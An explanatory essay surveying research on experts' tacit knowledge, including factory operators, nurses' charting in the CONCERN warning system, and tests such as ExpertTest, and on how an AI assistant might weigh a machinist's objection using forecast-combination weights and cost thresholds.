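A factory can also ask its workers to tell an assistant what they know while they work. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues spent two years trying this in two European detergent factories (*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, 2024). In the first trial, operators wore headsets and talked to a researcher playing the assistant. The researcher asked for each fault's symptoms, the part of the machine involved, the cause and the solution, and followed up when operators left something out. Noise made speech difficult, and the operators wanted shorter conversations. Later versions used text, live data from the production line, and eventually a language model that drew on manuals and operators' own reports to answer questions.

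The trials confirmed that operators know useful things that aren't in the manuals. One operator had restarted a stopped filling machine by pouring water over a canister. Operators were generally willing to share such solutions, which are easy for them to put into words and save everyone time.

They were more divided about how to tune the machines for speed. One operator said, "We always adjust to the specific product characteristics and line conditions", and thought colleagues' settings would be of little use. This may accurately describe skilled work, because room temperature and variations in the raw materials affect the best setting. It may also have been a way to defend a comfortable habit, since managers had noticed that some experienced operators ran the line much more slowly than others. The study didn't test which explanation was right, and the researchers turned to fault-finding,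 where the benefits were clearer to everyone.

Operators had other reasons for holding back. Recording a solution took effort that mostly benefited someone else, and many worried that managers would use the system to watch them or judge their performance unfairly. The workers' council had approved cameras that tracked operators' positions anonymously, but somebody covered one with a sticker, and the researchers switched the tracking off. Managers believed that some operators hid what they knew to keep their power. Some operators strongly disputed this, saying they already shared enough.

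*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reluctance among 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each participant worked through a realistic problem from their own occupation, explained their reasoning and discussed it with two simulated colleagues. A language model then extracted reusable know-how from what they had written. When asked whether an organisation could reuse this know-how, 23 of the 30 participants who expected AI systems to reuse it agreed (76.7%), compared with 30 of the 31 who expected human professionals to reuse it (96.8%).

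The sample was small and the organisation was imaginary, although a similar question about a real repository gave broadly similar results. People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, and five of them mentioned that they might be replaced, compared with one in the other group. They also said they would be more willing to contribute if they could later correct or withdraw what they shared.

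A machinist who says only "it sounds wrong" may be able to explain more but prefer not to. The assistant should not assume that a short answer means a weak reason. It might get a fuller one by saying who will see the answer and whether a manager could use it to judge the machinist's work, provided the shop keeps to those terms.

### Nurses' worry in the patient's record

Sometimes an assistant can use an expert's judgement without asking for it. Nurses who are worried about a patient often check them more closely and record the extra checks. The CONCERN early warning system, developed at Columbia University and other institutions, uses patterns in these records to estimate whether a patient is about to get worse. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) mentions changes that nurses may notice but that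 may not show up in measurements. For example, a patient might grow paler while needing slightly more oxygen, or their blood pressure might recover more slowly after nurses turn them in bed.

Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* describes a three-step method. Researchers identify patterns in what clinicians do, interpret them as signs of expert judgement, and use them to predict what happens to patients. One early model used only the times when staff entered vital signs, comments, notes and orders, not the measurements themselves. Two patients with the same blood pressure could therefore get different scores if a nurse had checked one of them four times in the night and the other only twice.

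The system in the trial used the structured entries and the nurses' written notes. Its developers trained it on 217,166 hospital stays to predict from one day's records whether a patient would deteriorate the next day. Deterioration meant death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an emergency-team call or a transfer to intensive care. The system updated its score every hour and showed it to the whole care team as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name.

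The trial took place in 74 units across four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The researchers randomly chose 37 units to see the scores, while the other 37 carried on as usual. Randomising whole units is called cluster randomisation, and it suits a tool that an entire team uses. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital encounters, excluding patients in palliative care and those with orders not to resuscitate.

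In the units with the scores, patients still in the analysis had a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given moment (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). Patients in these units also had stays about a tenth shorter and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, but a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

The extra transfers complicate the mortality result. Rossetti and colleagues counted 181 deaths in 33,024 encounters with CONCERN and 265 in 27,869 without it, or about 5.5 and 9.5 deaths per 1,000 encounters. The analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so it would have left out the death of a patient who unexpectedly went to intensive care and then died there. Since CONCERN increased these transfers, it could have moved some deaths out of the count without preventing them.

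Columbia University describes a later analysis of 1,013 encounters with an unplanned transfer from an ordinary acute ward. Patients from the CONCERN units died less often than those from the other units. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because teams that transfer patients sooner will also transfer some who are less ill. But earlier transfer is one way such a system could save lives, so the increase in transfers is not in itself evidence of harm.

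The trial tested the whole system, including how teams responded to the icon, and not just tacit knowledge. Frequent charting can reflect a doctor's order or a ward's routine as well as a nurse's worry. Charting habits differ between hospitals, but independent researchers found that the method also worked on data from 208 US hospitals. In a 2026 follow-up, Wan and colleagues found potential value in combining signs of nurses' concern with clinical measurements.

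CONCERN can show that a nurse is worried but not why, so a doctor who sees a red icon still has to go to the patient or ask the nurse. An assistant that uses the score also has to avoid counting the same worry twice. If the nurse's extra checks have raised the score, it already reflects part of the worry behind the nurse's spoken objection.

### Can a language model explain the expert?

Researchers have also tried to explain experts' decisions from records of them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* studies tutors' replies to children who had made a mistake in mathematics. Earlier researchers had collected 700 short conversations and asked expert teachers how they would have replied. They had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide, in which the tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy, and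 decides what the strategy should achieve.

In the new study, GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, read 320 of the conversations with both the novice's and the expert's reply, and wrote a guide to how expert teachers think. It then used either this guide or the one from the interviews to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and how human they sounded. Replies written with its own guide scored 0.246 points higher on average than those written with the interview guide.

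Most of the difference was in tone. The model's guide scored 0.448 points higher on care and 0.119 higher on sounding human. It also scored 0.170 higher on usefulness, but that difference was not statistically significant. The model's guide had tutors begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as only one option among many. The experts may have thought it too obvious to mention, in which case the model recovered something they could easily have said.

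The guide helped people too. In an online experiment, novice tutors read one of the guides, or none, before replying to five mistakes. Those without a guide scored 0.843 points below the experts. The gap was 0.429 points with the experts' guide and disappeared with the model's guide, although the model's guide again had a clear advantage over the experts' guide only for care.

A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any of the conversations did about as well as the experts' guide, so general knowledge of teaching accounts for much of the performance. Seeing the conversations added 0.284 points. General tips from a college's tutoring website matched the guide written from the conversations on the overall score, but replies based on that guide were more useful, so the model seems to have learned something specific to mathematics tutoring as well as a friendly manner.

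The title claims more than the experiment tested. The study measured whether a guide led to replies that a language model scored highly, not whether the guide described how the experts had decided. GPT-4o's replies with its own guide scored 0.675 points above the experts' replies, so the scoring must have rewarded something that the experts did less often. Experienced human tutors ranked a sample of replies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.707 overall but only 0.541 for usefulness. The main results also held with newer models from other companies. A guide can be useful to an assistant even if it isn't a faithful explanation, but the assistant should not present it to a machinist as the real reason for the machinist's decision.

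### What stated criteria leave out

A guide can improve on an expert's own account and still miss part of the expert's judgement. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how large that missing part is when people judge written work. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were real decisions, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper, whether an editor chose a story or whether readers voted for a joke.

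The researchers compared three ways of predicting these decisions. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether software passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the decisions, which could learn patterns that nobody had named. If the trained model predicts better than the stated criteria do, the researchers call the difference the articulability gap.

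They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, on which guessing scores 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that stated criteria capture is therefore

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{A_{\text{stated}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{full}} - 0.5},$$

where $A_{\text{stated}}$ is the accuracy of the checks and stated criteria together and $A_{\text{full}}$ is that of the trained model. For readers' votes on short stories, the two figures were 0.665 and 0.792. The share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, which leaves a gap of 43%.

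For whole fields, stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks varied more. The criteria missed 8% to 26% of the predictable preference across tasks in mathematics and 8% to 28% in software, though people often think both fields have checkable right answers. Surprisingly, stated criteria captured about 85% of what could be predicted about readers' votes on jokes.

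A gap could also appear because the researchers had missed some criteria or because the trained model had picked up something irrelevant, such as the time of day when an author posted a story. They searched for criteria with four methods, then used the proportion of new criteria in the last round to estimate how much further searching could add. They also removed the influence of irrelevant features and tried better wording and stronger models, but they still found gaps.

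Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations but did not show directly that people were using knowledge they could not state. Some of their evidence fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, since gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgement. But when two people examined texts with large gaps, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. A language model that applies the criterion "novel" to one story at a time may fail because it has no information about the other stories, whereas the trained model was trained on thousands of them. Similarly, a machinist may have a good word for a strange noise, but the word is only useful to someone who knows how the mill normally sounds.

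Whatever its cause, the gap affects which texts a model chooses. When the stated criteria and the trained model picked different papers from the same group, the trained model's pick was 4.4 times as likely to be the one researchers later cited heavily. The ratio was 2.1 for acceptance decisions and 1.4 for accepted answers to mathematics questions.

The researchers then asked what would happen if developers used stated criteria to select a model's output, as they often do in training. They generated 18 replies to each prompt and ranked them twice, once with the trained model and once by the stated criteria. The trained model's top reply was at about the 70th percentile by the stated criteria, while the top reply by the stated criteria was at only about the 60th percentile in the trained model's ranking. Choosing by stated criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than choosing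 with the trained model lost of the stated criteria. No people judged these replies, so both rankings could be wrong, and the researchers did not train a model on either ranking. The difference is also unsurprising, because the trained model had access to the stated criteria, which could not reflect what the model had learned.

These figures come from judgements of text, so they are weak evidence of how much a machinist could explain. But they are another reason an assistant shouldn't dismiss a machinist's objection just because it has refuted the explanation given for it. The objection should still count if the machinist's past objections have predicted trouble that the assistant missed. The shop can test that from its records, without any explanation from the machinist.

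## Testing whether an expert knows something the model does not

A machinist who is right less often than an AI assistant may still have information that would improve the assistant's recommendations. Comparing how often each is right therefore doesn't show whether the machinist has such information. The comparison helps if a shop must follow one of them and ignore the other.

### A worse forecaster with better information

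Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a small model. An outcome $Y$ depends on two quantities and some random noise:

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1$$

$X$ is what the records contain and $U$ is the expert's private information. The algorithm sees only $X$, so its best prediction is $X$ itself. The expert sees both but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is above or below zero, and is also somewhat erratic:

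$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}(X) + \operatorname{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2$$

Here "sign" means +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Alur and colleagues simulated this with $X$ spread evenly between −2 and 2, $U$ between −1 and 1, and both noise terms with a variance of 1. The algorithm's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Rescaling the expert's predictions as favourably as possible only reduced their error to 1.92. But the expert's predictions reflect $U$, which no algorithm can work out from $X$, so someone who understood how this expert thinks could combine the two predictions and reduce the error to about 1.21.

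Now suppose a second expert ignores $U$ and predicts $\operatorname{sign}(X) + \varepsilon_2$. This expert has nothing to add to the algorithm, but their mean squared error is also 2.67. The first expert gains accuracy by knowing the direction of $U$ but loses exactly as much by exaggerating its size, so a shop that looked only at accuracy could not tell them apart.

### What a written case leaves out

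In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another, diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. According to a Korean news report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), generalist physicians diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The report also cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or a team.

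These large margins are good evidence that the system reasons better than generalists from a written case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asked questions and ordered tests, and a separate language model with the case file replied in writing. When they asked for a finding that the published case didn't mention, this model invented one that fitted the rest of the case.

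A physician in this test could ask what an abdominal exam had found but could not press on the abdomen. Both sides worked from the same $X$, and the design removed $U$. The invented findings could not restore $U$ because they reflected what a language model would expect in such a patient, not anything about the real one. TechSpot mentions a similar gap in another study, in which an OpenAI model outperformed physicians using text records alone, without images, sounds or nonverbal cues.

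The MAI-DxO result therefore gives an assistant reason to trust its own reading of a chart over a generalist's, but much less reason to dismiss a doctor who has just examined the patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are studying the system with real patients, where doctors can notice things that nobody wrote down.

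### Swapping judgements between matched cases

Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test, ExpertTest, that can separate the two experts in their model. Its null hypothesis is that the outcome and the expert's judgement are independent given $X$:

$$H_0: \; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

In words, someone who already has the record learns nothing more about the outcome from hearing the expert's judgement. If the data contradict this, the expert is probably using something outside the record. The test has four steps:

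1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Measure the expert's total error on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement the expert made about the other. Then measure the error again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and count how often the swapped judgements do better than the real ones. Settle ties at random.

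An expert who relied only on the record could not tell the two cases in a pair apart, so swapping the judgements should help as often as it hurts. If swapping nearly always makes things worse, the expert was telling apart cases that look the same in the record. The proportion from the last step is approximately the p-value, the probability that such an expert would do this well by luck.

Suppose the machine shop logs every objection for a year but, as an expensive experiment, runs every job at the recommended feed anyway. It then pairs up jobs with the same steel, cutter, feed and hours of wear. Most pairs are uninformative, because both cutters survived or the machinist reacted to both jobs in the same way. But in 20 pairs one cutter broke and the other didn't, and the machinist had objected to only one of the two jobs. In 15 of those pairs, it was the job that broke the cutter. The probability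 of getting at least 15 right by guessing is

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}} \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2%. ExpertTest would give a slightly lower figure, about 1.3%, because it counts only half of the ties. If the machinist had been right in 12 of the 20 pairs, the probability would be about 25%, and the shop would have little evidence either way.

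Swapping a pair that the machinist got right adds one missed break and one false alarm, while swapping a pair they got wrong removes one of each. Because both errors rise or fall together, the shop doesn't need to decide whether a broken cutter is worse than a needless objection.

The shop does need enough records of what happened. In simulations by Alur and colleagues, an expert had to be right in about three-quarters of 25 informative pairs for the test to detect their extra knowledge 80% of the time. With 150 pairs, the expert had to be right in only about 60%. A small shop that seldom breaks a cutter may never collect that many, so finding nothing there would be only weak evidence that the machinist knows nothing the model doesn't. Testing a farmer's judgement about a field would be even harder if the results took ten years to appear.

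Loose matching causes the opposite error. In another simulation the expert had no private information, but when the researchers forced all 500 cases into pairs, the test wrongly detected expertise every time. The paired cases were too different, and the expert was responding to differences in the record. A shop should therefore discard jobs that have no close match, even if that leaves fewer pairs.

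### Doctors who were less accurate than a score

Alur and colleagues ran ExpertTest on 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors must decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine facts about the patient, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23.

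The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome, defined as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients had such an outcome, but the doctors admitted 86%, so their decisions were correct only 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, almost as many as the doctors' 99%.

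If accuracy were the right test, the hospitals could have replaced the doctors' decision with the rule. ExpertTest gave a different answer when the researchers paired patients who matched on the nine facts:

| Pairs tested | Pairs where swapping makes the doctors less accurate | Pairs where swapping makes them more accurate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
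| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

All 1,000 pairs matched exactly on the score's inputs. In 44 of them, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. They were inaccurate overall because they admitted so many people, but when they sent home only one of two patients with the same inputs, they usually chose the right one.

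The score leaves out a lot that a doctor can easily learn. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them, and the hospital's records may not either. A patient can tell a doctor about them in one sentence, so the doctors' advantage may not come from tacit knowledge at all. An assistant that read the whole chart might already have much of the information the doctors were using.

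Admission could also have influenced the outcome. A patient in the hospital is more likely to receive an urgent procedure than one at home, which would make the decision to admit look correct. Alur and colleagues argue that this effect was limited, because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure and patients wrongly sent home would show up as readmissions. However, they could not count patients who went to a hospital outside the system.

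### When no two records are the same

Nine coarse facts often coincide, but no two chest X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical records with a looser requirement, algorithmic indistinguishability. They start from a class of models $F$, such as all the algorithms that a hospital could realistically use. A group of cases $S$ is indistinguishable to that class if, within the group, no model's predictions track the outcome:

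$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in F,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number and the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The models may still know something about the group as a whole, such as that most of the patients in it are ill, but they are little help in telling which ones.

Alur and colleagues prove that if an expert's judgements correlate with the outcome within such a group, a simple formula based on those judgements will have a lower squared error in that group than any model in the class. The improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and outcome, minus $2\alpha$ because the models may still be slightly informative.

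One test of this used 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well over all 500 images. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for 148 of the images (nearly 30%), so they could not distinguish between the patients in this group, while the radiologists could to some extent tell which of them had atelectasis.

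That 30% is easy to overinterpret. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but also cleared 17 patients who had it. A hospital that let this radiologist overrule the algorithms would have made one fewer mistake. With the second radiologist, it would have made nine more mistakes.

The first radiologist's opinion was still informative. A patient in this group had a 72% chance of atelectasis, which rose to 79% if the radiologist agreed with the algorithms and fell to 49% if the radiologist disagreed. For a patient at 49%, another scan might be better than accepting either answer. The hospital can identify patients in this group in advance by checking whether all eight algorithms gave a positive result. An assistant could use the same approach to decide when to ask for a second opinion.

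The radiologists saw the same X-rays as the algorithms and had no other information about the patients. Whatever they added came from information in the X-rays that the algorithms failed to use, so a better algorithm might remove the radiologists' advantage. The answers treated as correct were the majority vote of five other radiologists, so a mistake common to the profession could be counted as insight. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for two of the four other conditions they examined and had too little data to be sure about the remaining two.

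In another of their experiments, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape room and guessed which teams had succeeded. The best-performing group of people was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. The researchers then used the algorithm to sort the photographs into groups within which simple decision trees should be unable to predict success. People's guesses still correlated with the result in every group, so they were picking up something that these models did not capture.

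### When the expert's action changes the outcome

Many practitioners act on their judgements and so affect what happens next, whereas a radiologist's opinion doesn't change whether a lung has already collapsed. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted ExpertTest for cases where the expert's actions affect the outcome, using records from Georgia State University. The university had given some students intensive advising, supported by software that flagged those at risk. At each meeting, advisors logged which of 20 kinds of help they had given, such as correcting a student's timetable.

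The researchers analysed 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They paired students with similar records, swapped the advisors' actions, rather than predictions, within each pair, and checked whether the link between actions and later results weakened. They looked for both positive and negative links because advisors often help students who are already in trouble, so even good help can accompany poor grades.

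Five kinds of help were statistically significantly linked to grades or to enrolling for the next term. For example, working on a degree plan was associated with high grades, while telling a student to make an appointment was associated with lower ones. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the logs, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisors' actions were "potentially" expertly targeted. For these five kinds of help, that figure is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement, because it counts every action of a kind that passed the test. The researchers also matched students on facts recorded at enrolment, so an advisor who merely looked up last term's grades could have seemed to have private information.

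The advisors' notes make it plausible that they have some real expertise. One advisor arranged classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult, information the university's software probably didn't have. But the notes also suggest a more ordinary explanation for some of the results, which is that students who ask for help with next term's timetable probably already intend to come back. Timetable advice would then predict enrolment even if it were useless.

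Schechtman and colleagues count an action as expertly targeted only if it helps, the advisor chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and that information is part of the reason it works. They prove that no amount of data on records, actions and outcomes alone can establish this, because a situation that meets all three conditions can produce exactly the same data as one that does not.

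A machinist who slows the feed after every objection creates the same difficulty. The shop could avoid it by running every job at 640, but it would be cheaper to toss a coin after each objection and slow down only on heads, provided that a broken cutter would not endanger anyone. The jobs left at 640 would show how often the machinist's objections come before a break, and comparing them with the slowed jobs would show whether slowing to 480 prevents breaks. A hospital can't ignore half of its nurses' worries, so it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the judgments of the Mayo Clinic reviewers, who assessed cases without knowing the nurses' scores.

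### From many cases to one objection

Even a clear result would not show whether the machinist's knowledge is tacit. The machinist who was right in 15 of 20 pairs might be hearing a faint change in pitch, or might know that some of the steel came from a different supplier. The shop could add the supplier to $X$ and run the test again. If the machinist's advantage disappeared, the supplier might be the explanation. But adding a fact also makes exact matches rarer, so the advantage could disappear because too few pairs were left to detect it.

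The test also describes past cases, while the assistant has to respond to one objection. A p-value of 2% does not mean that today's objection has a 98% chance of being right. The machinist was right in 75% of the informative pairs, but that isn't the chance either, because the shop selected pairs in which exactly one of the two cutters had broken, and breaks are much rarer in ordinary work.

Suppose cutters break on 20 of every 1,000 similar jobs, and the machinist objects to 98 of the 980 jobs that would have gone well. A machinist who is right three times as often as wrong in the informative pairs would object to about 5 of the 20 bad jobs. About 5 of the 103 objections would therefore come before a break, so the risk would be about 5% for jobs the machinist objects to, compared with 2% for all jobs.

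## How much weight an expert's objection should carry

A shop's records can show that the risk of a broken cutter rises from 2% to 5% when a machinist objects, but the shop may still not know whether to slow the mill down. That depends on how much the objection should change the assistant's estimate of the risk and on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the assistant and the machinist both want good brackets made cheaply and disagree only about the facts.

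### Combining two estimates

The two feed rates, 640 and 480, can be treated as two estimates of the best rate. Companies often have to combine such estimates, for instance when a statistical model and the sales managers each forecast next month's sales. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out which mix of two forecasts gives the smallest error, and *Too similar to combine* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) examines their result in detail.

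The calculation needs three facts about past errors. The standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_e$ measure how far the assistant and the expert typically miss. The correlation $r$ between their errors is positive when they tend to miss in the same direction. If the expert's estimate gets weight $w$ and the assistant's gets $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$w^2 s_e^2 + (1-w)^2 s_a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r s_a s_e.$$

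This is smallest where its slope with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives the expert's best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{s_a^2 - r s_a s_e}{s_a^2 + s_e^2 - 2 r s_a s_e}.$$

Suppose the machinist's errors are typically 1.5 times as large as the assistant's, so that $s_a = 1$ and $s_e = 1.5$, and that $r = 0.2$. The machinist's weight is then 0.7 / 2.65, or about 0.26. Although the machinist is less accurate, combining the two estimates reduces the error variance by about 18% compared with using the assistant's alone, because their errors partly cancel out. The assistant would move about a quarter of the way toward the machinist's figure, from 640 to 598 mm a minute.

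Moving halfway, to 560, would be best if the two were equally accurate. As the university course notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out, the best weight is then a half whatever the correlation. When one is less accurate, the correlation matters a great deal:

| Correlation between errors | Machinist's best weight | Combined feed rate (mm a minute) | Fall in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 591 | 31% |
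| 0.2 | 0.26 | 598 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 617 | 4% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 640 | none |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 678 | 5% |

The weight reaches zero when $r = s_a/s_e$, because the two terms in the numerator are then equal. Radchenko and colleagues give an example in which one estimate is the other plus unrelated noise. A machinist who looked at the recommended rate and turned the dial up or down at random would produce estimates like that. So a machinist with the same accuracy could deserve a weight of 0.31 or zero, depending on how strongly their errors correlate with the assistant's.

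Beyond that point the weight is negative, and the assistant would respond to a request for 480 by speeding up to 678. In that case both estimates share an error and the machinist's contains more of it, so the best rate probably lies on the other side of the assistant's estimate. However, when the two estimates are highly correlated and about equally accurate, small mistakes in measuring the errors can change the weight a lot. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues did better with other cut-offs when they combined professional economists' forecasts, but an assistant with data on a few dozen jobs from one machinist would be wise to use zero as its cut-off.

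The formula also assumes that neither side's estimates are too high or too low on average. If the machinist's figures were usually 60 too low, the assistant should raise the 480 to 540 before combining the two estimates, which would give about 614.

### When the weight is itself a guess

Nobody knows the size and correlation of the errors exactly, so the assistant has to estimate the weight from past jobs. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that errors in the estimated weight can make the combined forecast worse than a simple average, or even worse than one of the original forecasts. This helps explain why simple averages have done so well. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. In a recent forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination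 came third on yearly data.

Even so, an assistant shouldn't always give both estimates equal weight. Wang and colleagues warn that inaccurate forecasts can make an average less accurate. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, a simple average reduces the error variance by only about 4%. If the machinist's errors were twice as large as the assistant's, averaging would increase the variance by 45%.

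Giving an expert's objection too little weight is safer than giving it too much. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight reduces the error compared with ignoring the expert, so in the example anything up to 0.53 would help. An assistant with little evidence about a machinist can therefore move its estimate slightly towards the machinist's figure.

Asking a second machinist may add less than one would expect. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* reports that when sources tend to make the same mistakes, the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly. If all the machinists in a town are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the opinions of hundreds of them is about as accurate as averaging two whose errors are unrelated. The same applies in medicine. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement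 in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a proposal that a doctor who disagrees with an AI system should consult another doctor. The second doctor will probably add more by examining the patient than by reading the first doctor's notes.

A machinist may be surer of a limit than of a best value, and say only that nobody should run this mill above 500. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse decisions that follow the lower of the algorithm's figure and a human limit. In their example, software recommends charging $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, but the station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager refuses to go above $5.00. If the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the limit does not, the limit usually adds nothing once there is enough data. But it can still help if the algorithm lacks relevant context,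 such as a competitor's prices, or uses the wrong kind of model or faulty data. An assistant should therefore give the machinist's limit less weight as its records grow, unless there is reason to suspect one of these problems.

Feed rates are also harder to weight than sales forecasts, because a forecaster eventually finds out what sales were, while a shop never learns exactly what the best feed rate would have been. The shop does learn whether the cutter broke, so it may be easier to treat the machinist's objection as a warning than as an estimate.

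### An objection as a warning

Suppose the recommended feed rate is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 jobs. The machinist objects on 60 of those 100 jobs and on 45 (5%) of the other 900. Of the 105 objections, 60 are correct, so an objection raises the chance that the recommendation is wrong from 10% to about 57%. If the machinist doesn't object, the chance falls to about 4.5%, because the rate is wrong on only 40 of the remaining 895 jobs.

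A more nervous machinist might also object to 60 of the bad jobs, but to 270 (30%) of the good ones. Only 60 of the 330 objections would be correct, so each would raise the chance of error to about 18%. The nervous machinist's objections are weaker evidence because so many are false alarms.

In general, if $p$ is the probability that the recommendation is right, $s$ the share of wrong recommendations that the machinist objects to, and $f$ the share of right ones, the chance of error after an objection is

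$$q = \frac{s(1-p)}{s(1-p) + fp}.$$

Because skill varies from task to task, the assistant should use the figures for the kind of job in question where it can.

### What each mistake costs

Slowing down adds 100 seconds to a bracket. Suppose that a broken cutter, including the time to remake the bracket, costs the shop the equivalent of 1,000 seconds of machine time. On a single bracket, an assistant that wrongly refuses to defer therefore costs the shop 900 seconds more than it would have by deferring, while one that defers needlessly wastes 100 seconds. Deferring is cheaper on average when

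$$900q > 100(1-q), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{100}{100 + 900} = 10\%.$$

Both machinists' objections pass this threshold. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50%, and only the first machinist's would.

The 10% threshold equals the chance of error before anyone objects, so with these costs the assistant has no reason to prefer either feed rate until it hears from the machinist. Any objection that is more common on bad jobs than on good ones then makes deferring worthwhile. When one mistake costs this much more than the other, the assistant can be right to defer even to a machinist who raises many false alarms.

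This calculation assumes that the machinist's alternative is right whenever the recommendation is wrong. That may not be true, since a machinist could correctly hear a problem that needs a different spindle speed. The assistant should therefore compare the threshold with the chance that slowing to 480 will prevent a break. If slowing down works on only half of the bad jobs, that chance is about 29% for the first machinist, which still justifies deferring. For the nervous one it is about 9%, so the assistant should keep to 640 or look for a different remedy.

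### Cheap trials and decisions that can be undone

The tradeoff changes if the shop is making 300 brackets. Suppose the cutter will break on the first bracket if 640 is wrong. Trying one bracket at 640 then risks 900 seconds, while needlessly slowing the whole batch wastes 30,000 seconds. The trial loses less time on average unless the chance that 640 is wrong is above about 97%. So the first machinist's objection justifies slowing down for a single bracket, but not for the whole batch without a test.

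A trial is useful only if it would reveal the problem and a failure would do no serious harm. If the cutter wears gradually and breaks on the two-hundredth bracket, a good first bracket is weak evidence that the cutter will last. If a break could injure someone or damage the spindle, the shop shouldn't run the trial at 640. It could start at 480 and raise the feed in steps while the machinist listens for the sound to return.

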